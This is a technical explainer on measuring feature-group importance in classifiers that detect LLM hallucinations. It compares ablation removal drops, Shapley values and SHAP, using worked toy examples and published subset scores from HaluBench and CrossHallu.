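# Feature-group ablation and SHAP for hallucination classifiers: why removal drops do not add up and how to report importance

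## Hallucination classifiers and the two ways of measuring their signals

A hallucination classifier, or hallucination detector, is a small model that predicts whether a large language model's answer is false or lacks support in the source text it draws on. Its inputs come from the language model's own computation: how probable each word was, how the model spread its attention, and what its internal layers contained. Researchers train the classifier on answers already labeled sound or hallucinated, and it then estimates the probability that a new answer is hallucinated. The main appeal is that running the language model already produces these signals. Checking answers against an outside database adds complexity and delay, as *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

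Papers on these detectors often claim that one signal matters more than the others, and they support the claim mainly with ablation or SHAP. Ablation removes a signal and measures how much worse the detector gets. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) list an ablation among their contributions in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) trained a tree-based classifier on measures of disagreement between a language model's layers, and concluded from SHAP scores that disagreement in the middle layers was the strongest predictor of hallucination. Ablation and SHAP measure different quantities, and they can rank the same signals differently.

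### From an answer to a row of numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector at each layer (the hidden state), a set of weights over the earlier tokens (attention), and finally a probability for each token that could come next. Each of these gives a hallucination classifier a family of signals.

Hidden states are the largest family. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer into a single vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. It leaves out the tokens of the question and the context because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same passage share them. It then rescales the vector and feeds it into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

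The best-known attention signal is the lookback ratio of Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and for each head they compute

$$LR = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

where $A$ is the average attention weight per token, first over the supplied context and then over the tokens generated so far. A ratio near 0.5 means that a context token and a newly written token get about equal weight; a low ratio means that the head mostly attends to the model's own output. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a stretch of text becomes 1,024 ratios, averaged over its tokens, and again a logistic regression does the rest.

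Token probabilities need far fewer numbers. Quevedo and colleagues get by with four, and they take them from an "evaluator" model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues have a sample hallucination that begins "The capital of France is Berlin", and it will do here, with invented probabilities. Suppose the evaluator gives the six words 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.02. The first five were its favourites at their positions; at the sixth it favoured "Paris", at 0.96. The four features are then:

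- the lowest probability of any word in the answer, 0.02
- the average probability, 0.80
- the largest gap between the evaluator's favourite and the word actually written, 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94
- the smallest gap, over all positions, between the most and the least likely word in the vocabulary, about 0.90

The answer is now represented by the vector (0.02, 0.80, 0.94, 0.90). A detector that uses all three families of features appends the lookback ratios and the averaged hidden state to this vector. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) similarly concatenates hidden-state, attention and probability features before passing them to a small neural network.

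A feature group is a set of such inputs that the researcher keeps or removes together. A group can have only a few inputs. For example, the classifier in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) has three output-probability features in one group and four attention features in the other.

### Scoring subsets of the signals

Measuring a feature group's contribution requires a metric for the detector's performance, such as AUROC or F1. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged). Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a cut-off score above which the detector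 flags an answer.

$N$ is the full set of feature groups, and the subset score $v(S)$ is the performance of a classifier that has only the groups in $S$. Researchers mostly use two differences between subset scores to measure a group's signal.

$$\text{standalone gain of } i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\text{removal drop of } i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The standalone gain of group $i$ is how much it raises the score above $v(\varnothing)$, the score with no features, when the classifier uses that group alone. The removal drop is how much the full detector's score falls when the researcher removes group $i$ and trains a new classifier on the rest. Under AUROC, $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.5. Under F1, it depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. A detector that flags every answer scores 0.33 if a fifth are hallucinated and 0.67 if half are.

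Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, published subset scores of this kind. They ran existing answers, together with their contexts, through small "proxy" models and collected seven attention features, nine features of the next-token probabilities and 64 compressed hidden-state features. They report F1, with the cut-off chosen on separate validation data, on the ground that a deployed detector has to label each answer. These are the scores on HaluBench, a hallucination benchmark, with the proxy of 8 billion parameters:

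| Groups available to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.637 |
| Probabilities | 0.665 |
| Hidden states | 0.742 |
| Attention + probabilities | 0.675 |
| Attention + hidden states | 0.746 |
| Probabilities + hidden states | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.756 |

The removal drops follow by subtraction: 0.081 for hidden states, 0.010 for probabilities and 0.002 for attention. Attention features alone get a classifier to 0.637, and yet the full detector hardly misses them. (A difference of 0.002 is nothing to lean on in any case. The test sets hold between 150 and 546 groups of related examples, and Volodichev and colleagues themselves call the uncertainty in F1 differences substantial.)

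Removal drops can also be negative. On RAGTruth QA, a set of question-answering examples, the 4-billion-parameter proxy scores 0.528 with all three groups and between 0.541 and 0.547 with any two of them, so removing any one group improves the detector. Extra features give a classifier more chances to fit accidents of its training data, which can lower its test score. A drop of zero therefore does not mean that the signal contains no information.

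### What "removed" means

A fitted classifier expects a value for every feature, so removing one requires a workaround. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they then observe, and how they summarize the results as one number per feature. Three kinds of removal matter for hallucination detectors.

The researcher can retrain the detector without the group, as in the removal drop above. Retraining gives the remaining groups new weights, and if one of them carries much the same information as the missing group, the detector relies on that one instead. A developer can use this method to find out whether the detector could work without the signal.

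The researcher can instead keep the classifier as it is and shuffle the group's values across the test answers, so that each answer gets another answer's values. The loss in performance is the permutation importance. Because the classifier is not retrained, it cannot learn to rely more on the other groups, so a group with a removal drop near zero may still have a large permutation importance. Shuffling also produces combinations of values that no real answer could have. For example, shuffling only the lowest token probability can give an answer a minimum token probability of 0.9 and an average of 0.3.

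The researcher can instead fill the slots with background values. These can be a constant, such as zero or the feature's mean. A more careful method is to draw many replacement values from a sample of answers and average the classifier's outputs over them. Filling the slots this way works on a single answer without retraining, and SHAP relies on it in practice.

### Averaging over orders

Both the standalone gain and the removal drop look at a group in just one situation, either first through the door or last. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players, covers every situation in between. For $n$ groups, the Shapley value of group $i$ is

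$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the improvement from adding $i$ to a classifier that already has the groups in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ come before $i$. One can therefore also compute the formula's value by adding the groups one at a time in every possible order, recording the improvement from adding $i$ in each, and taking the unweighted average.

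Three feature groups can be added in six orders. With the HaluBench scores above, attention comes first in two of them and adds $0.637 - v(\varnothing)$ each time. It adds 0.010 in the one order where it follows probabilities alone, 0.004 in the one where it follows hidden states alone, and 0.002 in each of the two where it comes last. The average is $0.215 - v(\varnothing)/3$. The same calculation gives $0.233 - v(\varnothing)/3$ for probabilities and $0.307 - v(\varnothing)/3$ for hidden states. Nearly all of the credit to attention comes from the two orders in which it is added first. Before rounding, the three values sum to $0.756 - v(\varnothing)$, the full detector's gain over having no features, because the improvements within any one order add up to that total, whereas removal drops need not.

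Shapley values take more training than removal drops because they need a score for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ feature groups, which is 8 for three groups and 1,024 for ten. Removal drops need $n + 1$ scores.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the same formula to a different game. In SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) the payoff is one prediction of one fitted model. Let $f$ be the trained classifier and $x$ the features of one answer. The value of a subset of features is

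$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

or the output one would expect from the classifier knowing only the features in $S$. With no features known, this is the average prediction; with all of them known, it is the actual prediction $f(x)$. The SHAP values $\phi_j$ are the Shapley values of this game, and so they satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum over features, only the Shapley formula has this property and also meets two other requirements. An absent feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes but relies on that feature at least as much as before.

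The conditional average is hard to compute, so common software takes a shortcut and draws the unknown features from background answers without regard to the known ones. When features are correlated, this produces impossible rows, as the shuffling test does. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability, but they acknowledge that other researchers see benefits in the shortcut. Tree-based classifiers have their own, faster algorithm.

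For a linear model with independent features, SHAP values can be computed without sampling. Lundberg and Lee show that $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If a logistic regression puts a weight of −4 on the lowest token probability, and that feature averages 0.30 over all answers, its SHAP value for the Berlin answer is −4 × (0.02 − 0.30) = +1.12. This value is in log-odds, the scale of the weighted sum before it is converted to a probability. The low probability of "Berlin" therefore pushed the prediction towards "hallucinated" by 1.12.

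SHAP values apply to single answers, so researchers usually rank features by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over $m$ answers, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}|\phi_j(x^{(k)})|$. Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel.

This calculation does not use the label that says whether the answer was hallucinated. If the annotators had marked the Berlin answer as sound, its SHAP value would still be +1.12. Labels affect SHAP values only through the classifier's training. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the classifier's output. A removal drop is the difference between two scores computed against labels, so it measures how much correct detection is lost when the feature is removed. Suppose a detector has learned from its training data to score long answers as more likely to be hallucinated, but length is unrelated to truth in the test data. On that test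 data, length would have large SHAP values and a removal drop of zero or below.

Averaging over orders does not cause this, since Covert and colleagues list methods such as SAGE that apply Shapley's formula to the loss against labels over a whole dataset. Measuring against labels can also mislead. On the unfiltered answers of HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 from the answer alone, without the question or context, so they filtered the data. Without the filter, a signal that only tracked the wording of the answers could have had a real removal drop.

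### Interaction and dependence

Two relations between features can make a group's contribution depend on the order in which groups are added or removed. A feature interaction means that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. For example, when a safe-deposit box needs both the customer's key and the bank's key, neither key opens it alone. Dependence, or redundancy, means that the features are statistically related, so one can partly replace another. For example, a bathroom scale and the notch you use on your belt both reflect your weight, so you can notice weight gain without the scale.

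Features can interact even when they are statistically independent, just as the two keys can belong to people who have never met. Features can also be dependent without interacting. The lowest and the average token probability of an answer tend to fall together, since one very improbable word lowers both, but a logistic regression adds their weighted values, so they do not interact on the log-odds scale. Lundberg and Lee explain that SHAP has to average over the orders in which features can be added because the order matters if the model is non-linear or the features are not independent. For subset scores, the interaction term $m(S)$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the groups in $S$ are present. It measures the combined result but does not show whether interaction or dependence produced it.

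## A two-signal classifier worked by hand

In the HaluBench scores of Volodichev and colleagues, attention features did fairly well alone, yet removing them barely lowered the full detector's score. The reason is hard to identify with 80 features and a few hundred groups of test examples. A classifier with two yes-or-no signals can be worked out by hand, and it produces most of the patterns that make ablation tables hard to interpret.

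Signal A is 1 when the language model was uncertain while it wrote the answer. Signal B is 1 when no source supports the answer. Each is 1 for half of the answers and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data. An answer is a hallucination exactly when both signals are 1, so a quarter of the answers are hallucinations. This rule could hold if a confident model can answer correctly without a source, and an uncertain model can answer correctly when it has a source to copy from. Every score here is for the best possible classifier using the signals it has, with unlimited data, so overfitting and sampling noise don't affect the scores.

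### Accuracy and AUROC disagree

With no signals, the best a classifier can do is call every answer sound, which is right 75% of the time. Suppose it sees only A. When A is 0, the answer is always sound. When A is 1, the answer is a hallucination half of the time, so the classifier is right half of the time whichever label it picks. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as with no signals. B alone also gives 0.75, and both signals together give 1.0.

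Measured by accuracy, each signal therefore has a standalone gain of zero and a removal drop of 0.25. The two drops sum to 0.50, twice the full classifier's 0.25 improvement over no classifier, so they can't be read as shares of that improvement.

The result reverses under AUROC. A classifier with only A ranks answers with A = 1, which include every hallucination, above those with A = 0. The sound answers come in three equally common kinds. Two have A = 0 and rank below every hallucination. The third has A = 1 and B = 0 and ties with the hallucinations, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.833. Removing either signal lowers AUROC from 1 to 0.833, a drop of 0.167. The two drops sum to 0.333, which is less than the total gain of 0.5.

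Both calculations use the same answers, signals and hallucination rule, but the metrics respond differently to a classifier that has only one signal. Learning A moves the probability of hallucination from 0.25 to either 0 or 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls, so learning A doesn't change it unless the classifier also has B. AUROC depends on the order of the answers, and A alone already puts most pairs in the right order, which leaves B little to add.

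The classifiers can also be scored with F1 and mean squared error. For F1, the classifier without signals flags every answer, and the classifier with one signal flags every answer that has that signal. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

| Metric | No signals | One signal | Both | Standalone gain, each | Removal drop, each | Sum of drops | Total gain |
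|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Mean squared error | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

By F1 the drops come close to adding up, and by accuracy they are off by a factor of two.

### Exclusive-or and a copied signal

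Suppose instead that an answer is a hallucination when exactly one of the two signals is 1, the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. This rule is unrealistic for hallucinations, but it is the extreme case of signals that work only together. Half of the answers are now hallucinations. Knowing only A or only B leaves the probability of hallucination at 0.5, so either signal alone scores 0.5 on accuracy and AUROC, the same as no signal, and would look worthless in a table of standalone scores. Both together score 1.0. Removing either one lowers the score by 0.5, which makes each signal look responsible for the whole gain, and the two drops sum to twice that gain.

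The opposite extreme keeps the original AND rule but makes B an exact copy of A. Real detectors come close to this when two features summarize the same token probabilities. An answer is now a hallucination whenever A is 1, which is half of the time. Accuracy and AUROC are 0.5 with neither signal and 1.0 with A, B or both. The total gain is therefore 0.5, but both removal drops are zero. Each zero is correct, because the developer can remove either signal without lowering the scores. But a developer who concludes from the two zeros that neither signal matters, and removes both, is left with a classifier that performs at chance.

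### Interaction terms

All of these sums follow from one decomposition. The interaction term of a set of groups is what remains of its score after subtracting the terms of all smaller subsets:

$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T), \qquad m(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$$

For a single group this gives $m(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. For a pair it gives

$$m(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

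For the AND classifier, the pair's term is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 0.25 with accuracy and 1 − 0.833 − 0.833 + 0.5 = −0.167 with AUROC. The term is 0.5 for XOR and −0.5 for the copy.

Game theorists call $m(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) points out that $m$ is the only function whose values over all the subsets of any set add up to that set's score. The paper expresses standalone gains, Shapley values and removal drops as different sums of these values. The algebra holds for any numbers assigned to subsets, including accuracy, AUROC, or a single prediction.

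The standalone gain is the simplest, since it is $m(\{i\})$ by definition. For the removal drop, note that $v(N)$ is the sum of all the terms, and $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ is the sum of those that do not involve $i$. Subtracting leaves the terms that do:

$$\text{removal drop of } i = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S)$$

The Shapley value takes one more step. Add the groups one at a time in a random order. The term $m(S)$ enters the score at the moment when the last member of $S$ arrives, and the formula credits it to that member. Each of the $|S|$ members is equally likely to be the last, so on average each gets an equal part:

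$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Now add up the removal drops of all the groups. The term of a pair appears in two drops, the term of a triple in three, and in general $m(S)$ appears once for each member of $S$. Hence

$$\sum_i \text{drop}_i = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} |S|\, m(S), \qquad v(N) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} m(S)$$

The removal drops together count the pair's term twice, while the total gain counts it once. Shapley values split that term evenly between the two signals. For the AND classifier, they come to 0.125 per signal by accuracy and 0.25 by AUROC. People disagree about whether an even split is right when the groups contribute in different ways.

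With two groups, the sum of the drops minus the total gain is exactly $m(\{A,B\})$, so the mismatch has the same sign as the interaction term. With more groups, the signs are harder to interpret. For example, three identical copies of one perfect signal score 1.0 in any combination, and using none of them scores 0.5. Each single term is then 0.5, each pair's term is −0.5, and the triple's term is +0.5. The triple's term is positive only because the three p
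air terms subtract too much, not because the three signals achieve something jointly.

The HaluBench scores look similar. Calculating their terms requires the F1 of a detector with no features, which is 0.5 if a third of the answers are hallucinations and the detector flags everything. The single terms are then 0.137 for attention, 0.165 for probabilities and 0.242 for hidden states. The pair terms are −0.127 for attention and probabilities, −0.133 for attention and hidden states, and −0.153 for probabilities and hidden states. The triple term is +0.125. Attention's removal drop is 0.137 − 0.127 − 0.133 + 0.125 = 0.002, because the terms it shares with the other groups cancel nearly all of its standalone gain.

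### SHAP on the same classifiers

For SHAP, let the fitted model be the AND rule, which outputs 1 for a predicted hallucination and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.25. For an answer with both signals on, the expected output is 0.5 when one signal is known and 1 when both are known. Signal A therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.375, and signal B has the same value.

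For an answer with A = 1 and B = 0, the output is 0. A raises the expected output by 0.25 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds nothing, because B = 0 has already fixed the output at 0. A's SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.125. B lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0 if it comes first and from 0.5 to 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.375.

| A | B | Model output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
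|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Each row sums to the output minus 0.25. The SHAP documentation works through the same AND model in *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models* and gives the same values for the first and last rows. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* includes a case that mirrors the mixed rows, with one feature on and the other off. Its values are 0.385 and −0.145, on data with an average output of 0.76. With independent fair signals, the average would be 0.75 and the values 0.375 and −0.125.

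Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, also use the AND rule, with disease risk as the output. A patient with both fever and cough has a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20, and SHAP attributes 30 of the 60 extra points to each symptom. They asked 34 people recruited online to divide the extra points, and most often the answer was an equal split, although some gave more to fever.

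An equal split is easy to defend when both signals are on. In the second row of the table, the model predicts with certainty that the answer is sound, but A surprisingly has a positive SHAP value, because uncertainty makes a hallucination more likely on average. That result depends on the background answers used to fill in unknown values. If the background contains only answers with neither signal, both SHAP values in the second row become zero, and those in the first row become 0.5 each.

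Over the four equally common rows, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for both A and B. This equals the removal drop in accuracy, but only by coincidence, as two other rules show. For XOR, every SHAP value is +0.25 or −0.25, so the mean absolute value is again 0.25 for each signal, but the removal drop is 0.5. Under a graded rule, the probability of hallucination is 0 with neither signal, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. A model that outputs this probability is linear, and its SHAP values are also all +0.25 or −0.25, but removing either signal does not lower accuracy, for a reason specific to accuracy that is explained later. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would therefore look identical for all three detectors, although removing a signal lowers their accuracy by 0.25, 0.5 and 0 respectively.

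The copied signal produces the sharpest disagreement. A decision tree trained on it needs only one split to predict perfectly, and A and B are equally good for that split, so the software picks one more or less arbitrarily. Tree SHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for trees, takes the branch the answer belongs to when the split's feature is known, and averages the branches by their share of the training data when it is unknown. If the software picks A, B appears in no split, so knowing B doesn't change the prediction. B's SHAP value is then zero for every answer, and A's is +0.5 or −0.5.

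SHAP assigns all of the importance to A. If the developer removes A and retrains, the new tree splits on B and the score stays at 1.0. Both results are correct, because the fitted tree relies completely on A, but the developer can drop A and retrain without lowering the score. Permutation importance matches SHAP here, since shuffling A in the test data lowers the fitted tree's accuracy to 0.5.

The credit also depends on the kind of model. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights would give two copies of a signal equal weights, so SHAP would rank them equally. A researcher who trained a tree and a regression on the same features could publish different rankings for detectors that flag the same answers.

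Shapley's formula can also give credit to an unused copy. Under the conditional definition of SHAP, knowing B means knowing A, so B determines the output as well as A does, and each gets half the credit. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, prove the corresponding result for a whole dataset. When the score of a set is the share of a function's variance that the set explains, two inputs that determine each other have equal Shapley values, even if the function's formula mentions only one of them. They also show that an imperfect copy gets credit. For two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$, and a function that returns the first, the unused input gets $\rho^2/2$ of the variance and the used one gets the rest. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input gets about 40%.

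### When the drops do add up

Removal drops sum to the total gain when the metric is squared error, the feature groups are independent of one another, and the probability of hallucination is a sum of separate contributions, one from each group.

Write $Y$ for the outcome and $X_i$ for the features in group $i$. The third condition is

$$E[Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_n] = c + \sum_i g_i(X_i)$$

where each $g_i$ averages to zero. Under squared error, the best prediction from the groups in $S$ is the expected outcome given those groups, and the improvement over having no features is the variance of that prediction:

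$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid X_S]\bigr)$$

Because the groups are independent, knowing those in $S$ says nothing about the others, and the unknown contributions average out to zero. The best prediction is therefore $c + \sum_{i \in S} g_i(X_i)$. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{Var}(g_i(X_i))$$

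Adding group $i$ improves the score by $\mathrm{Var}(g_i(X_i))$ no matter which groups are already included. Every interaction term of two or more groups is therefore zero, and the group's standalone gain, Shapley value and removal drop are equal. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) states this result for two groups of features, and the argument above extends it to any number.

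The graded rule meets all three conditions. Each of its two signals lowers the mean squared error by 0.0625, whether it is used alone or added after the other, and together they lower it by 0.125.

The AND classifier meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Its squared-error drops sum to 0.25, which is 4/3 of the total gain of 0.1875. Hoyt and Owen (2020) call this ratio the mean dimension in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, and study it for functions of independent inputs with variance explained as the score. In that setting, each interaction term is a variance and cannot be negative, so the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 for additive functions. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) proves the underlying identity by the exchange of sums used above. The ratio for XOR is 2, the highest possible with two inputs. For a neural network that recognizes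 handwritten digits from 784 pixels, Hoyt and Owen found ratios between 1.35 and 2.0, and inferred that the network mostly uses its pixels one, two or three at a time.

The third condition is stricter than it looks because it concerns probabilities. A logistic regression with an intercept of −6 and a weight of 4 on each signal predicts a probability of 0.002 with neither signal, 0.12 with one and 0.88 with both, which approximates the AND rule. The signals do not interact on the log-odds scale, but they interact strongly on the probability scale, where the first signal adds about 0.12 and the second adds 0.76. Many hallucination detectors are logistic regressions, so there is no reason to expect their removal drops to add up, even with perfectly independent feature groups.

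### Why a mismatch does not prove interaction

Any one of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold, and one failure is enough to stop the removal drops from adding up. The AND classifier under squared error isolates the effect of interaction from the effects of dependence and the metric.

König and colleagues illustrate dependence without interaction using exam scores. A student gets 4 points for doing the homework and 2 for attending a review session, and the points add. Half of the students do each, but three quarters of them do exactly one of the two. Homework alone explains 2.25 units of the variance in scores, attendance alone explains 0, and together they explain all 3. Attendance explains nothing alone because most students who attend skipped the homework, and the homework points they miss on average exactly cancel the 2 points they gain. The removal drops are 3 for homework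 and 0.75 for attendance, which sum to 3.75, more than the total of 3. So dependence does not always mean that features can replace one another. Dependence made the drops sum to less than the total for the copied signal, but here it makes them sum to more, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of interaction.

The choice of metric alone can also keep removal drops from adding up. In the graded rule, the signals are independent, their contributions to the probability add, and the squared-error drops sum correctly. Accuracy under the same rule is 50% with no signals and 75% with A alone. Adding B changes the probability for every answer but never makes the opposite label the better guess. When the signals agree, A alone already gives the right label, and when they disagree, both labels are equally likely. Accuracy therefore stays at 75%, and both removal drops are zero. An ablation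 table would show the same drops for two copies of one signal, although A and B share no information. The problem is smaller with AUROC, which is 0.5 with no signals, 0.75 with one and 0.875 with both. Its removal drops sum to 0.25, while the total gain is 0.375.

If the drops add up to more or less than the total gain, the cause may be interaction between the groups, dependence between them, or the curve of the metric. Switching from accuracy or AUROC to squared error removes the last of these. Neither that switch nor Shapley values computed from the same scores can separate interaction from dependence, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this among the known limitations of Shapley values. König and colleagues separate the two by fitting an additional model that allows no interaction between the groups.

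Removal drops that add up exactly are no more conclusive than drops that don't, because interaction and dependence can cancel out. König and colleagues construct two datasets with identical scores for every subset of features, although one has neither interaction nor dependence and the other has both. The same cancellation occurs in the AND classifier if the signals agree in two thirds of the answers instead of half, with both on in one third of the answers and both off in another third. Under squared error, each signal alone then explains 1/9, and together they explain 2/9. Each removal drop is also 1/9, so the drops add up exactly even though the signals are correlated and neither can establish a hallucination without the other.

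## CrossHallu: a detector with every combination of feature groups published

Calculating Shapley values and interaction terms requires a score for every subset of the feature groups. Few papers on hallucination detectors report all of these scores, but Alansari and colleagues do. They sorted their features into three groups and trained a detector on each of the seven possible combinations, for six language models and nine pairings of training and test data. This gives 54 full sets of scores. They also shuffled each group in the finished detectors without retraining, so removal with and without retraining can be compared on the same features.

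### What the detectors see

The study tests whether a detector trained in one language or on one set of questions still works on another. The English questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The Arabic questions come from a translation of TruthfulQA that keeps 772 of the 817 questions, and from HalluScore, a set of 827 questions written for Arabic. Six small open models answered the questions, and GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A human annotator labeled 180 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of them.

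Alansari and colleagues' hidden-state features measure only how much the hidden state changes between layers, whereas *Grounding Probes* gives its classifier the hidden-state vector itself. They sample every second layer and compare each sampled layer with the next, using cosine similarity (whether two vectors point in the same direction) and Wasserstein distance (how far one set of values has to move to match another). They then average both measures over the answer's tokens, which yields 30 numbers for a model with 32 layers. The attention features apply the same two measures to the attention weights of the layers in between, which yields another 30. Both groups track changes through the same stack of layers, so some overlap between them would not be surprising.

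The probability features summarise the model's confidence over the answer. They include the lowest probability of the most likely token at any step, the average jump in that probability from one token to the next, and the number of steps at which it was below 0.1.

The detector is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor, so retraining it for every combination of feature groups takes little compute. Each score is an average over six random seeds. The test set has 193 answers for each version of TruthfulQA and 206 for HalluScore.

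The table shows the AUROC of three of the 54 detectors on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. Phi4-mini is a compact multilingual model from Microsoft, Qwen2.5 is a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and Silma is a 9-billion-parameter model tuned for Arabic.

| Groups available to the detector | Phi4-mini, Arabic TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5, HalluScore | Silma, trained on English, tested on Arabic |
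|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 73.6 | 67.7 | 32.4 |
| Attention | 65.2 | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| Probabilities | 66.1 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Hidden states + attention | 72.6 | 77.5 | 38.9 |
| Hidden states + probabilities | 75.5 | 71.2 | 37.6 |
| Attention + probabilities | 76.9 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| All three | 77.6 | 76.2 | 43.3 |

### Phi4-mini: best alone, cheapest to remove

For Phi4-mini, hidden states are the best feature group when used alone, beating chance by 23.6 points, compared with 16.1 for probabilities and 15.2 for attention. But removing them from the full detector causes the smallest drop, 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 for attention and 5.0 for probabilities. The three removal drops sum to 7.8 points, while the full detector beats chance by 27.6.

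The Shapley values are 10.9 for hidden states, 9.3 for probabilities and 7.4 for attention, which sum to 27.6. They are calculated from the seven scores in the same way as for HaluBench.

Hidden states have a slightly higher Shapley value than probabilities (10.9 points against 9.3), but which group is more useful depends on whether the detector already has attention features. Hidden states lead by 7.5 points when each group is used alone, while probabilities lead by 4.3 when each is paired with attention. With three groups, the gap between two Shapley values is the average of these two comparisons, here 1.6 points. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would think the two groups about equally useful.

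The interaction terms, calculated as for the two-signal classifier, are −16.2 for hidden states and attention, −14.2 for hidden states and probabilities, −4.4 for attention and probabilities, and +7.5 for all three. The removal drop of hidden states is the sum of the terms that involve them: 23.6 − 16.2 − 14.2 + 7.5 = 0.7.

It is tempting to read −16.2 and −14.2 as the amount of information that the groups share, but AUROC produces negative terms even for groups that share nothing, as it did under the graded rule. A rough yardstick shows how much of each term this explains. Suppose that each group gives every answer a score, that the scores of hallucinated and of sound answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the groups are independent within each class. Let $z$ be the value below which a standard bell curve has a share of its area equal to the AUROC. Two such groups combine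 as

$$z_{12}^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$$

and a third group adds its own $z^2$ in the same way.

| Groups | AUROC if independent | Published AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states + attention | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Hidden states + probabilities | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| Attention + probabilities | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| All three | 80.2 | 77.6 |

On this yardstick, independent groups would have interaction terms of −11.7, −12.2 and −9.7 for the three pairs, so most of the −14.2 is what two unrelated groups would show. Independence explains the removal drop of hidden states less well. The drop would be nearly 9 points if the groups were independent, but it is 0.7. The largest discrepancy is in attention and probabilities, the two weaker groups that remain. Together they do about 5 points better than expected under independence, so they can substitute for hidden states, the strongest group.

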